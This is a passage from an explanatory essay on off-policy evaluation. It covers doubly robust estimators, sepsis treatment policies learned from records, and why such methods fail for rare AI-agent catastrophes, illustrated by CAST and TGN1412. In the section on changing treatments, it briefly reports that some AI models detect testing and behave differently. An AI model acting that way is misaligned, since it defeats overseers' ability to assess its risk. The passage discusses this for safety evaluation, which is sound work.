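| Doubly robust | 157.21 | 5.32 |

The worst errors came from a few very large weights, which multiplied the outcome model's mistakes on people with very small estimated propensities. More data did not help. When both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimator's root mean squared error was 12.96 with samples of 200. When at least one model was right, it was between 1.17 and 1.75 with samples of 1,000.

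Kang and Schafer built this example themselves and did not claim that it represents every problem. Other ways of combining the two models did better, including rescaling the weights, but none they tried beat the outcome model alone. The example applies less directly to a company that randomized its agent's actions and recorded the probabilities, because such a company has the correct weights.

A doubly robust estimator may have a large error even when its propensity model is correct. Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, simulated 10,000 data sets of 500 people with a true treatment effect of 1. They tested an estimator that combined a correct propensity model with a wrong outcome model. When 40% of people received the treatment and the two groups were similar, its root mean squared error was 0.14. When only 10% received it and the groups differed greatly, the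 error rose to 4.06, which was worse than using the wrong outcome model alone (1.13) or weighting with the correct propensity model alone (2.00). The theoretical protection from a correct propensity model depends on having enough data, and far more data is needed when some propensities are very small.

Yang and colleagues also point out that a correct outcome model is more accurate alone than as part of a doubly robust estimator. In the same difficult setting, with both models right, the doubly robust estimator's error was 2.31 and the outcome model's was 0.51. They recommend trimming or overlap weights when the groups differ greatly. Trimming people with propensities below 5% or above 95% reduced the error of 4.06 to 0.26. In Log 2, however, the propensity of deletion is 0.1% in every alert, so this trimming rule would remove the entire log.

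### Simulations with rare outcomes

Researchers have often avoided outcome models when events are few. Karim and Hu (2026) report in *Which Regularized Propensity-Score and Doubly Robust Methods Are Best Calibrated* that one earlier study left out doubly robust methods on the grounds that outcome models fail with few events. *An application of the Causal Roadmap in two safety monitoring case studies* used a doubly robust method, but in one of its case studies events were so rare that the analysts had difficulty fitting large outcome models and relied mainly on the propensities to adjust for differences between patients.

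Karim and Hu compared ten methods on simulated data based on a large US health survey. They set the true effect to zero, so any estimated effect was an error. When only 9.4% of people received the treatment, one common weighting method had an average error of −5.2 per 1,000. Replacing the weighting with targeted estimation, with the same fitted propensities, reduced the average error to about −0.1 per 1,000.

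When the outcome was rare, affecting 9.3% of people or about 420 in each simulated sample of 4,500, most of the targeted methods produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 92% to 93% of the time. A more flexible version reached 94.6%. The weighting method's intervals were too wide and contained the true value almost 99% of the time. In safety work, an interval that is too narrow is usually more dangerous than one that is too wide.

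Small propensities can degrade confidence intervals more than rare outcomes did in that study. *Performance of Cross‐Validated Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation* tested how targeted methods perform as positivity comes closer to failing. In large samples, the intervals from one version that used random forests contained the true value 79% to 92% of the time. Fitting the models on one part of the data and applying them to another generally helped, although some versions that did this produced intervals that were too wide in small samples.

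Hatamyar and Kreif (2023), in *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes*, studied how to choose a policy rather than evaluate one. They simulated samples of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 people, about a quarter of whom received a treatment. A harmful outcome affected 40% to 55% of people in some simulations and 2% to 6% in others. They used each method to learn a rule for whom to treat, then compared the rule's benefit with that of an ideal rule that treated exactly the people who would gain. The table gives the share of the ideal benefit achieved by simple decision trees learned from one type of doubly robust score.

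| What determines who benefits | 500 people, common outcome | 500 people, rare outcome | 5,000 people, common outcome | 5,000 people, rare outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded trait | 37% | 54% | 71% | 84% |
| One recorded trait | 76% | 41% | 94% | 65% |
| Several recorded traits | 36% | 56% | 54% | 74% |

The learned rules did much worse when outcomes were rare in the second case, but not in the others. The comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity, because the common and rare versions used different formulas for who benefits. The trees were also limited to two levels, and in the third case even the best possible tree could achieve only about 61% to 67% of the ideal benefit for common outcomes, compared with about 80% for rare ones. More data helped in every case.

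Trees learned from a model's estimates of each person's benefit often did better than trees learned from doubly robust scores. With 500 people, a rare outcome and no useful recorded trait, trees learned from the estimates achieved 81% of the ideal benefit, compared with 54% for trees learned from the scores. But doubly robust scores helped when the model was poor. In the third case, again with 500 people and a rare outcome, the model was Bayesian additive regression trees, and the trees learned from its estimates achieved 8% of the ideal benefit, compared with 55% for those learned from the doubly robust scores.

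Hatamyar and Kreif then applied the methods to health insurance and infant deaths in Indonesia, using records of 10,622 births with a death rate of 2.6%. For one learned rule, the doubly robust scores implied 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 births than under the opposite rule, while the model's own estimates implied six fewer. In the simulations, the model's own estimates had been closer to the truth for such rules, so Hatamyar and Kreif judged the doubly robust figure too optimistic.

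## Estimating treatment policies from patient records

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust both as the patient's condition changes. If a doctor chooses among five levels of each treatment every four hours, two days of care involve 12 decisions, with about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible treatment sequences. A randomized trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance, can compare only a few of these sequences, and trying an untested rule for choosing doses on patients may be unethical.

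Doctors disagree about the right doses, so hospital records contain many similar patients who received different treatments. This makes medicine the model case for off-policy evaluation. The doctors' past practice is the behavior policy, a proposed treatment rule is the target policy, and the outcome is usually survival or death. In most of the data sets described here, between 16% and 44% of patients died.

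### Three assumptions at the bedside

The estimates are valid only if there are no unmeasured confounders, which are unrecorded influences on both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 500 of them have cold, mottled skin that nobody wrote down. Of those 500, 40% die, compared with 10% of the others. Doctors give a drug that has no effect to 80% of the patients with mottled skin and 20% of the rest. Then 34% of the treated patients die, compared with 16% of the untreated ones, so the drug appears to more than double the risk of death.

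Positivity fails when doctors treat all patients of some kind the same way. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes the sickest sepsis patients, most of whom receive aggressive treatment and many of whom die anyway. A standard learning program trained on such records tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients. The records included many deaths after aggressive treatment and almost no data on what happens without it.

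Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is the one that would have followed if the target policy had prescribed the same treatment. This assumption fails when a single label covers different treatments. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) puts every fluid dose above 530 ml in four hours into one category. One patient in that category might receive 600 ml in a slow drip and another three liters in the first hour. An estimate for the category reflects the mix of doses and rates that doctors gave in the past, which may differ from what a hospital following the policy would give.

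### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn a sepsis policy from patient records. They used 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital from MIMIC-III, a public database, and trained the program on 80% of them. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's care into four-hour periods and described each period with 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then clustered the periods into 750 groups of similar cases, which served as the patient's possible states. The 25 possible actions were the combinations of five levels of fluids and five levels of vasopressors.

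The researchers counted how often each action had led from one state to another. They used these counts to simulate an intensive care unit and computed the policy with the highest expected score in the simulation. The score was +100 if a patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. They left out any transition that appeared fewer than five times, to keep the policy close to doctors' experience.

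They repeated the process with 500 different clusterings and evaluated each policy on the other 20% of the Boston patients, using self-normalized importance sampling. They kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. Its median estimated score there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

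A score of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, but 16.4% of the patients in the second database died in hospital. Halving mortality by adjusting two existing treatments would be remarkable, especially since 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed, as Komorowski and colleagues noted. Choosing the best of 500 policies favors policies that scored well on the test patients by chance. Testing on the second database guards against this, but not against a bias that affects both databases.

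The weights are another reason for doubt. The AI Clinician recommends one action in each state, so a patient whose doctor departed from that recommendation even once would normally get a weight of zero. To avoid this, the researchers evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and divides the other 1% among the remaining 24 actions. Every patient then gets some weight, but if the doctor was equally likely to take either action, a single disagreement makes that weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would.

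### How few patients carry the estimate

Gottesman and colleagues measured how much data such evaluations actually use. Their study appeared five months before the AI Clinician paper, and the two share three authors. They used records of 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database, again defined 750 states and 25 actions, and repeatedly set aside a fifth of the patients for testing.

| Policy | Test patients whose whole treatment matched | Average stay of those patients |
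|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 of 3,855 | 3.7 periods |
| Doctors' most common action in every state | 167 of 3,855 | 6 periods |
| All test patients | 3,855 | 13 periods |

Even the policy closest to ordinary practice matched only about 4% of patients. A long stay gives a doctor more chances to depart from the policy, so the matching patients had unusually short stays. Even if they were typical, 25 patients would be too few to estimate mortality precisely. If five died, the 95% interval for the mortality rate would run from 7% to 41%.

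Gottesman and colleagues tried four versions of importance sampling, two of them doubly robust, but none solved the problem. The versions without self-normalization gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. One self-normalized version gave believable values, but a policy of never treating anyone appeared to do best. Only patients whose doctors had seen no need for either treatment matched that policy, and they were healthier from the start. The self-normalized doubly robust version favored the learned policy, but it relied on an outcome model whose own estimate implied that nobody would die.

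Gottesman and colleagues' results also undermine the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendation. They plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses and got a U-shaped curve with its lowest point near zero, as expected for a good policy. But they got similar curves for policies that recommended random doses or no treatment. Doctors give large doses to the sickest patients, and most of the recommended doses were small, so a large difference usually meant that the patient was very ill.

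The learned policy also depended on arbitrary choices. With 100 states instead of 750, restarting the clustering program from a different random point produced policies that agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), several of the same researchers advised readers to check the effective number of patients, whether the program had all the information doctors used, and whether its goal made medical sense. For example, a program rewarded only for normal blood pressure might give harmful amounts of vasopressors.

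### The dispute over untreated patients

There was a similar warning sign in the AI Clinician's results, where a policy of giving neither fluids nor vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argued that the evaluation was at fault. When patients die despite the best available care, their deaths count against the doctors but barely affect the score of a policy that would have treated them differently. A policy can therefore score well by differing from the doctors in the hardest cases.

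Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour periods. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary might then show normal pressure together with a vasopressor, and a program could learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug. They built their own version using one-hour periods and the records of 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In one case they examined, this version recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target.

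Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was a different model trained on a small part of their data, and that one patient is weak evidence. They agreed that the no-drug policy scored well because its estimate came from the healthiest patients. But they argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited from the same bias, because it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did.

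That answers one version of the objection, but it does not show that the patients who matched the AI Clinician's advice were typical. According to the reply, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This is reassuring about single decisions but much less so about a whole stay, because if doctors take the recommended action 5% of the time, only about one patient in 400 will receive it twice in a row. Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready for use on patients, and Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept that needed prospective testing, on new patients.

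Some later studies examined how doctors respond to this kind of advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the AI Clinician's suggestions in an experiment with 24 patient scenarios, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied clinicians' acceptance of a model based on the AI Clinician. Such experiments can show whether advice changes prescriptions, but not whether it saves lives.

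### When to start vasopressin

In septic shock, a patient's blood pressure stays dangerously low despite fluids. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add another, vasopressin, but there is little guidance on when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a program to make one decision each hour, whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with short-term measures such as blood pressure.

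They tested the resulting rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, compared with 31% under the doctors, and usually at a lower dose of norepinephrine. Importance sampling favored the rule. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule than when it did not (95% interval, 9% to 27%).

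Reducing each decision to two options makes matching easier, but the rule still differed greatly from practice. Among patients for whom both the rule and the doctor chose vasopressin, only 14% received it in the hour that the rule recommended. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour periods, gave the parts of the reward equal weight, or reduced the importance of later outcomes.

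Earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in mortality, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study. Those trials tested the drug and not this timing rule, so they don't refute it. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care physician, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that the program makes better decisions than clinicians. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested the rule only on existing records and called for randomized trials before doctors use it. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported that the researchers planned to introduce it in clinical settings.

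Prospective evidence exists for simpler tools that warn doctors a patient may have sepsis but do not choose the treatment. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of one such tool, TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. However, the clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

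### Allowing for hidden confounding

No statistical test can prove that the records contain every confounder, but researchers can use a sensitivity analysis to work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change their conclusion.

One version limits how far the true odds of treatment can be from the odds estimated from the records. Call the largest possible factor between them Γ (gamma). In the example of the patients with mottled skin, the records give everyone the same 50% chance of treatment, which is odds of 1. If Γ is 2, the true odds for any patient lie between 1/2 and 2, so the true chance of treatment lies between 1/3 and 2/3 and the weight on a treated patient lies between 1.5 and 3. Giving the largest weight to every treated patient who died and the smallest to every survivor produces the highest possible mortality under treatment:

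(170 × 3) / (170 × 3 + 330 × 1.5) = 51%

Reversing the weights gives the lowest possible mortality, 20%. The same calculation for the untreated patients completes the table.

| Γ | Mortality if everyone received the drug | Mortality if nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 34% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 26% to 44% | 11% to 22% |
| 2 | 20% to 51% | 9% to 28% |
| 4 | 11% to 67% | 5% to 43% |

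The drug still looks harmful when Γ is 1.5, but the ranges overlap when Γ is 2. In the example, the true value of Γ is 4, and the true mortality is 25% with or without the drug. An analyst with only the records could not calculate Γ and would have to ask doctors what else influenced their choices.

Kalimouttou and colleagues used a summary called the E-value, which is the smallest association a hidden confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio *R* above 1, it is

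*R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

Inverting their odds ratio of 0.81 gives 1.23. Because death was common in their data, this is larger than the corresponding risk ratio, and a standard approximation corrects for that by taking the square root. That gives *R* = 1.11 and an E-value of 1.46, the figure they reported. A confounder linked to both following the rule and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 could therefore account for the whole apparent benefit. The same formula gives 1.27 for the end of their 95% interval closest to no effect, so a confounder of that strength could make the result statistically insignificant.

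These are modest associations for intensive care. The records did not include the source of each patient's infection or when doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly matter that much. The researchers also checked an outcome that the rule should not affect, whether a patient died in an odd-numbered or even-numbered period, and found no significant association. This is mildly reassuring but does not rule out a confounder that affects survival itself.

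The problem is worse for sequences of decisions because errors in the weights multiply. If hidden confounding can change each weight by a factor of 1.2, it can change the product over 13 decisions by a factor of about 11. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) addresses this sequential case.

### Asking clinicians about the other treatment

Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, propose asking clinicians what they think would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Their answers can provide information about treatments missing from the records without putting any patient at risk.

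Adding the answers to the data as extra patients would bias the estimate. Suppose one patient has an outcome of 1 and another has an outcome of 0, whatever the treatment, so the true average is 1/2. If a clinician annotates only the first patient and the analyst adds the answer as a third patient, the average becomes 2/3. Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each patient's weight between the real outcome and the annotations. When clinicians have annotated every alternative and the analyst divides the weight equally, the estimate for a single decision is the average over patients of

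*t*(*a*|*x*) × *y* + Σ *t*(*a*′|*x*) × *g*(*a*′)

Here *a* is the treatment the patient received and *y* is the real outcome. The sum runs over the other treatments *a*′, and *g*(*a*′) is the outcome the clinician predicted for each. The doctors' propensities no longer appear, so there are no large weights. Positivity is easier to satisfy because each treatment in the target policy needs either real outcomes or annotations.

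The accuracy of the annotations matters most where real data are absent. Tang and Wiens showed that a wrong annotation adds bias in proportion to how much the estimate relies on annotations for that treatment. If no doctor ever gave the treatment, the estimate relies entirely on annotations. If a policy would give such a treatment to 10% of patients, and clinicians' predictions of its mortality are five percentage points too low, the policy's estimated mortality will be half a point too low, however many patients the records contain.

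Predictions are harder when treatment is long. The clinician has to imagine the other treatment followed by everything the target policy would do, but will more naturally imagine it followed by usual care. Tang and Wiens tested the effect of this mismatch in a sepsis simulator, with 50 data sets of 1,000 patients each.

| Method | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling without annotations | 0.113 |
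| Annotations added as extra patients | 0.128 |
| New method, perfect annotations | 0.013 |
| New method, annotations that assume usual care afterwards | 0.070 |
| Same annotations, corrected with a model fitted to the data | 0.028 |

The new method did better than ordinary importance sampling even with the wrong kind of annotation. But the annotations came from the simulator, so the experiment shows how the estimator handles certain errors, not how accurately real clinicians would predict. Annotating all 24 alternatives in every period for the 3,855 test patients in the study by Gottesman and colleagues would also take about 1.2 million predictions. Tang and Wiens suggest collecting some annotations and training a model to fill in the rest, which could introduce more errors.

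### Learning which treatments to avoid

Finding the best treatment requires good estimates for all the alternatives, but recognizing a dangerous one may require only records of what followed it. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to learn which treatments doctors should avoid. It defines a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. A patient may reach a dead-end many hours before death, so the last treatment before a death did not necessarily cause it.

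Their method estimates *d*(*x*, *a*), the probability that a patient in state *x* will die after treatment *a* even if all later treatment is as good as possible. It then limits how often a policy may choose that treatment:

*t*(*a*|*x*) ≤ 1 − *d*(*x*, *a*)

If a treatment leads to death 80% of the time even with the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. Fatemi and colleagues proved that this rule limits the use of treatments that lead to dead-ends, without anyone having to identify the dead-ends in advance. The rule is better suited to high risks than low ones, since it would let a policy choose a treatment with a one-in-1,000 risk of death up to 99.9% of the time.

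To learn these probabilities from records, the researchers trained one neural network to estimate the risk of death and another to estimate the chance of recovery. They flagged a state as a probable dead-end only when both estimates supported this. Applied to sepsis patients in intensive care, the method indicated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients had reduced their chances of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. The networks also detected serious deterioration four to eight hours before doctors intervened.

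Fatemi and colleagues note that networks of this kind tend to be too optimistic, so the method will miss some dead-ends. Hidden confounding can cause the opposite error. If doctors reserve a treatment for patients who already look close to death, and the records do not show why, the treatment will seem to cause deaths it did not cause. The method also needs many recorded deaths, and it can learn little about treatments that doctors never gave.

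### What frequent deaths make possible

About 4,100 of the 10,217 patients in the external test of the vasopressin rule died. With that many deaths, confounding is a bigger worry than chance in evaluating a single decision that doctors already make in different ways. Chance matters more for a long sequence of recommendations, because only a few dozen patients may have received the whole sequence. Gottesman and colleagues therefore concluded in their guidelines that patient records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

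Frequent deaths also make it practical to check an estimate with a randomized trial. If following the vasopressin rule reduced mortality from 40% to 35%, a trial of about 3,000 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Random assignment would, on average, balance hidden confounders, which no analysis of the records can rule out.

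## Where the clinical lessons fail for rare catastrophes

Analysts have used old patient records to estimate how well a new treatment policy would work, though some of the sepsis estimates are shaky because they relied on a few dozen patients. Even if those estimates were good, they would show that analysts can estimate from old logs how dangerous an AI agent's new policy would be only if five more premises were true. These premises hold fairly well in intensive care but poorly for rare catastrophes.

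### The outcome occurs in the data

Many sepsis patients die, so analysts can estimate mortality from a modest number of records. If 40% of patients die under a policy, records of 150 patients treated under it give a mortality estimate with a standard error of a tenth of the true rate. Estimating the disk agent's catastrophe rate with the same relative precision takes about a million alerts handled under the target policy.

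Hospitals have also learned from past deaths what to record. Doctors track blood pressure and kidney function because they have seen which changes tend to come before death. Nobody has that guidance for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the log may omit the one fact that would predict it, such as the number of copies of each volume.

### Practice varies

Disagreement among doctors helps analysts because two patients who got different doses may differ mainly in which doctor was on duty.

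Designers of a safe agent try to remove variation in dangerous actions, and the few examples that remain are likely to be unusual. If an agent almost never deletes volumes, the deletions in its log may come from garbled alerts, software faults or an attacker's instructions. They are a poor guide to what would happen if the agent deleted a volume in response to one in ten ordinary alerts, just as accidental poisonings are to a drug's effects at normal doses.

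### Cases are independent

One sepsis patient's death does not usually make another's more likely, so a thousand patient records are close to a thousand separate trials. But an input that makes one copy of an AI model fail will probably make the other copies fail too, so a thousand copies amount to far fewer separate trials.

Suppose 1,000 companies each run the disk agent for a month and none loses a backup. If their risks were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on each company's monthly risk, at 95% confidence. But if the agent fails only when a storage supplier changes its date format, which affects every company at once, the whole month counts as a single trial and the upper bound rises to 95%.

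Most cases will fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two companies' outcomes, *n* companies provide roughly as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 companies, a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective number to 91, and a correlation of 0.1 reduces it to ten. A clean log gives no estimate of ρ, because nobody can measure the correlation between outcomes that never vary.

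Failures with a common trigger may all happen before anyone can react, whereas the first of several independent failures can serve as a warning to everyone else. A single event may also harm people who never used the system, as an attack on a power grid would, and leave no unaffected group for comparison.

### The treatment stays the same

Norepinephrine stays the same drug from year to year, even if the care around it changes, but developers replace AI models and change their instructions and tools. One version's clean record is evidence about the next only if the two behave alike. Suppose the disk agent makes ten deletions a day and the company replaces the model every 60 days. Each version makes 600 deletions, so even if they all go well, the upper limit on that version's risk is 0.5% per deletion. Pooling the records of several versions would lower the limit, but that assumes the new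 version is no more dangerous than the old ones.

Some AI models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do. People also search for inputs that make an agent fail, whereas nobody searches for the patient whom a drug will kill. Once attackers find such an input, they can submit it far more often than it appeared in the log.

### An average is what matters

Average mortality is a sensible way to judge a treatment policy. If a new policy lowers it from 40% to 35%, a hospital would normally adopt the policy because more patients survive, even though some may die who would have lived under the old one.

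Averages can also work for the disk agent, depending on who bears the losses. Suppose each deletion saves $100 and has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying a backup worth $50,000. The average loss is then $50 per deletion, leaving an average gain of $50. If 10,000 customers make one deletion each, about ten will lose their backups, and the supplier could arrange to compensate them from the customers' combined savings of $1 million. But suppose a single company makes all 10,000 deletions and would go bankrupt after the first loss. Its average gain hardly matters, because its chance of getting through all the deletions without a loss is about one in 22,000.

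Averaging also makes a one-in-1,000 chance that 1,000 customers all lose their backups count the same as the certain loss of one backup. When harm is irreparable, people need to know the worst outcomes and how likely they are, but a log has the least data about those outcomes.

### What AI logs do better

AI developers have some advantages over hospital researchers. One is that they can know the exact propensity of each action, which is the probability that the agent would choose it. The software has to store this probability when the agent acts, because a record of the action alone does not contain it.

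Developers can also record everything the agent used to choose. A doctor may notice mottled skin and never write it down, but the disk agent can respond only to the information it receives. If the log contains all that information, and the only other influence on the choice is a random draw with known probabilities, there can be no hidden confounding for that decision. Confounding can return if a person approves some of the deletions, because that person may know things that aren't in the log.

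Finally, developers can run the same situation many times, for example by restoring a copy of a server and presenting the AI with the same alert a thousand times. A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The table shows how much these advantages help where each premise fails.

| Premise | What exact records and reruns can add | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
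| The outcome occurs in the data | Testers may produce the harm in a copy of the system | A real case with which to check the copy |
| Practice varies | Testers can force the missing action in a copy | The action's consequences in the real world |
| Cases are independent | Repeated runs may reveal a trigger that affects every copy | Independent trials, since every run uses the same model |
| The treatment stays the same | Testers can run each new version on old situations | Assurance that the version behaves the same way outside tests |
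| An average is what matters | Nothing | A way to judge risks that nobody can afford to average |

Knowing the exact probability of each action and everything the AI saw when choosing it solves problems that were serious in the sepsis studies, but those problems are not the main obstacle to learning to avoid catastrophes. Rerunning a situation in a copy helps more, but only to the extent that the copy matches the original.

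### A warning sign that misled doctors

Medicine has developed other methods for harms that have not yet appeared. One is the *surrogate endpoint*, a proxy that researchers use because it appears sooner or more often than the outcome they care about.

The best-known failure of a surrogate involves drugs given after heart attacks. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* retells the reasoning for using them. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which can cause extra beats, and these can turn into a fatal rhythm. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats were therefore expected to save lives.

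The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this idea. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning that patient to the drug or a placebo. They stopped testing two drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. NEJM Journal Watch reported the final totals, which cover an average of ten months.

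| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed the warning sign and more than doubled the death rate. There was one extra death for every 21 patients on the drugs, which an individual doctor would probably not have noticed among patients already at high risk. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of higher mortality.

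Less serious events gave no warning either. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the two groups had similar rates of arrhythmias and of events caused by poor blood supply to the heart, but these events were more often fatal in patients on the drugs. Someone who counted only the nonfatal events would have concluded that the drugs were harmless.

Even a good predictor of harm can be a bad way to judge a change aimed at that predictor. Extra beats could have predicted death well among untreated patients and still have been a bad way to judge a drug, because the drug affected the risk of death in other ways. Similarly, suppose a company counts how often staff have to restore deleted data from a second copy, and changes its agent to skip any volume that someone opened in the past 90 days. Complaints about missing files will fall, but people seldom open backups, so the agent may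 now delete more of them.

Researchers could discover the failure only by counting deaths, and 89 patients died in the main trial. Nobody can check a proxy for an unprecedented catastrophe this way. The result may not even transfer to other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended it from people who had recently had a heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions.

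Philosophers disagree about what the case shows. Howick presents the standard reading, that it shows statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replies that the drug industry's financial interests distorted the research, so the case is not a fair test of mechanistic reasoning. The dispute matters for unprecedented catastrophes because there is no statistical evidence about them, so reasoning about mechanisms may be all that is available. Even on Holman's reading, reasoning from a plausible mechanism was not enough to protect patients.

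### The TGN1412 trial

Researchers have to choose the first human dose of a new drug without any data from people. On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in London received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that activates T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped the drug would treat autoimmune diseases and a type of leukemia.

*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes earlier tests in which monkeys received up to 50 mg per kilogram of body weight each week for four weeks with no sign of toxicity. The volunteers received 0.1 mg per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the highest monkey dose.

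All six had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated them, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006) that the six were critically ill within 12 to 16 hours, with lung injury and kidney failure. All survived, but two needed prolonged organ support, and one of those two developed patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

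*Cancer immunotherapy trials* (Emens, Butterfield and colleagues, 2016) explains why the earlier tests did not reveal the danger. The antibody TGN1412 acts on a receptor called CD28, which is the same in monkeys and humans. But some of the monkeys' T cells lose this receptor as they mature. The corresponding human cells keep it, and they caused the reaction. Laboratory rodents have few such cells because they live in clean rooms and are exposed to few infections. Human blood cells did not react in the laboratory either, because T cells circulating in the blood lose a background level of activation that the antibody needs. Researchers later restored this activation by growing the cells packed closely together, as they are in tissue.

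The tests in monkeys, rodents and blood cells all showed no sign of danger, for reasons unrelated to the drug's safety in people. More data of the same kind would have made TeGenero more confident without making the men safer. The explanation may be incomplete, since *Living in LALA land* argues that researchers underestimated the role of another part of the antibody.

The documents that went to the ethics committee had mentioned a possible release of cytokines, the signaling molecules that drive inflammation, but described the risk as low. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) also notes that TeGenero assumed, without explaining why, that the antibody would act mainly on the T cells that restrain immune reactions. It seemed to do so in rodents, but most T cells carry CD28. The working party thought that the failure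 to explore this surprising selectivity might be the root cause of the disaster.

The dosing schedule made the harm worse. The first man received the antibody at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00. The earliest severe headache began 50 minutes after an infusion, so by the time the first man could have shown symptoms, the fifth was due for his dose. Waiting two hours after the first dose would probably have spared the other five men.

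### Rules for first doses

An expert group led by the immunologist Gordon Duff investigated the trial for the British government. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the group advised giving the first dose of such a drug to only one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop before giving it to anyone else. The Royal Statistical Society's working party wanted researchers to justify the interval between volunteers, and to exclude healthy volunteers from trials with a high expected risk.

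European regulators issued rules in 2007 and later revised them. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) describes two ways to choose a starting dose. Researchers can take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals, convert it to a human equivalent, and reduce it by a safety factor. Or they can estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, using tests on human cells and calculations of how much of the drug will bind to its target. The choice of method depends partly on how well the animals represent humans.

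Emens and colleagues say that the second approach would have led to a TGN1412 dose 200 times lower, or 0.0005 mg per kilogram. This estimate relies on the method of growing cells close together, which researchers developed only after the trial. A simpler calculation might still have revealed the danger. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* reports that later analyses found the dose had occupied about 90% of the available receptors, whereas a safe first dose of an activating antibody typically occupies well under 10%.

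The agency also expects researchers to give the active drug to one volunteer first (sentinel dosing) and review that person's results before treating the rest of the group. Researchers then raise the dose in steps, up to a maximum exposure fixed in advance. In trials on healthy volunteers, they must stop dosing if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in a group have severe but less dangerous ones.

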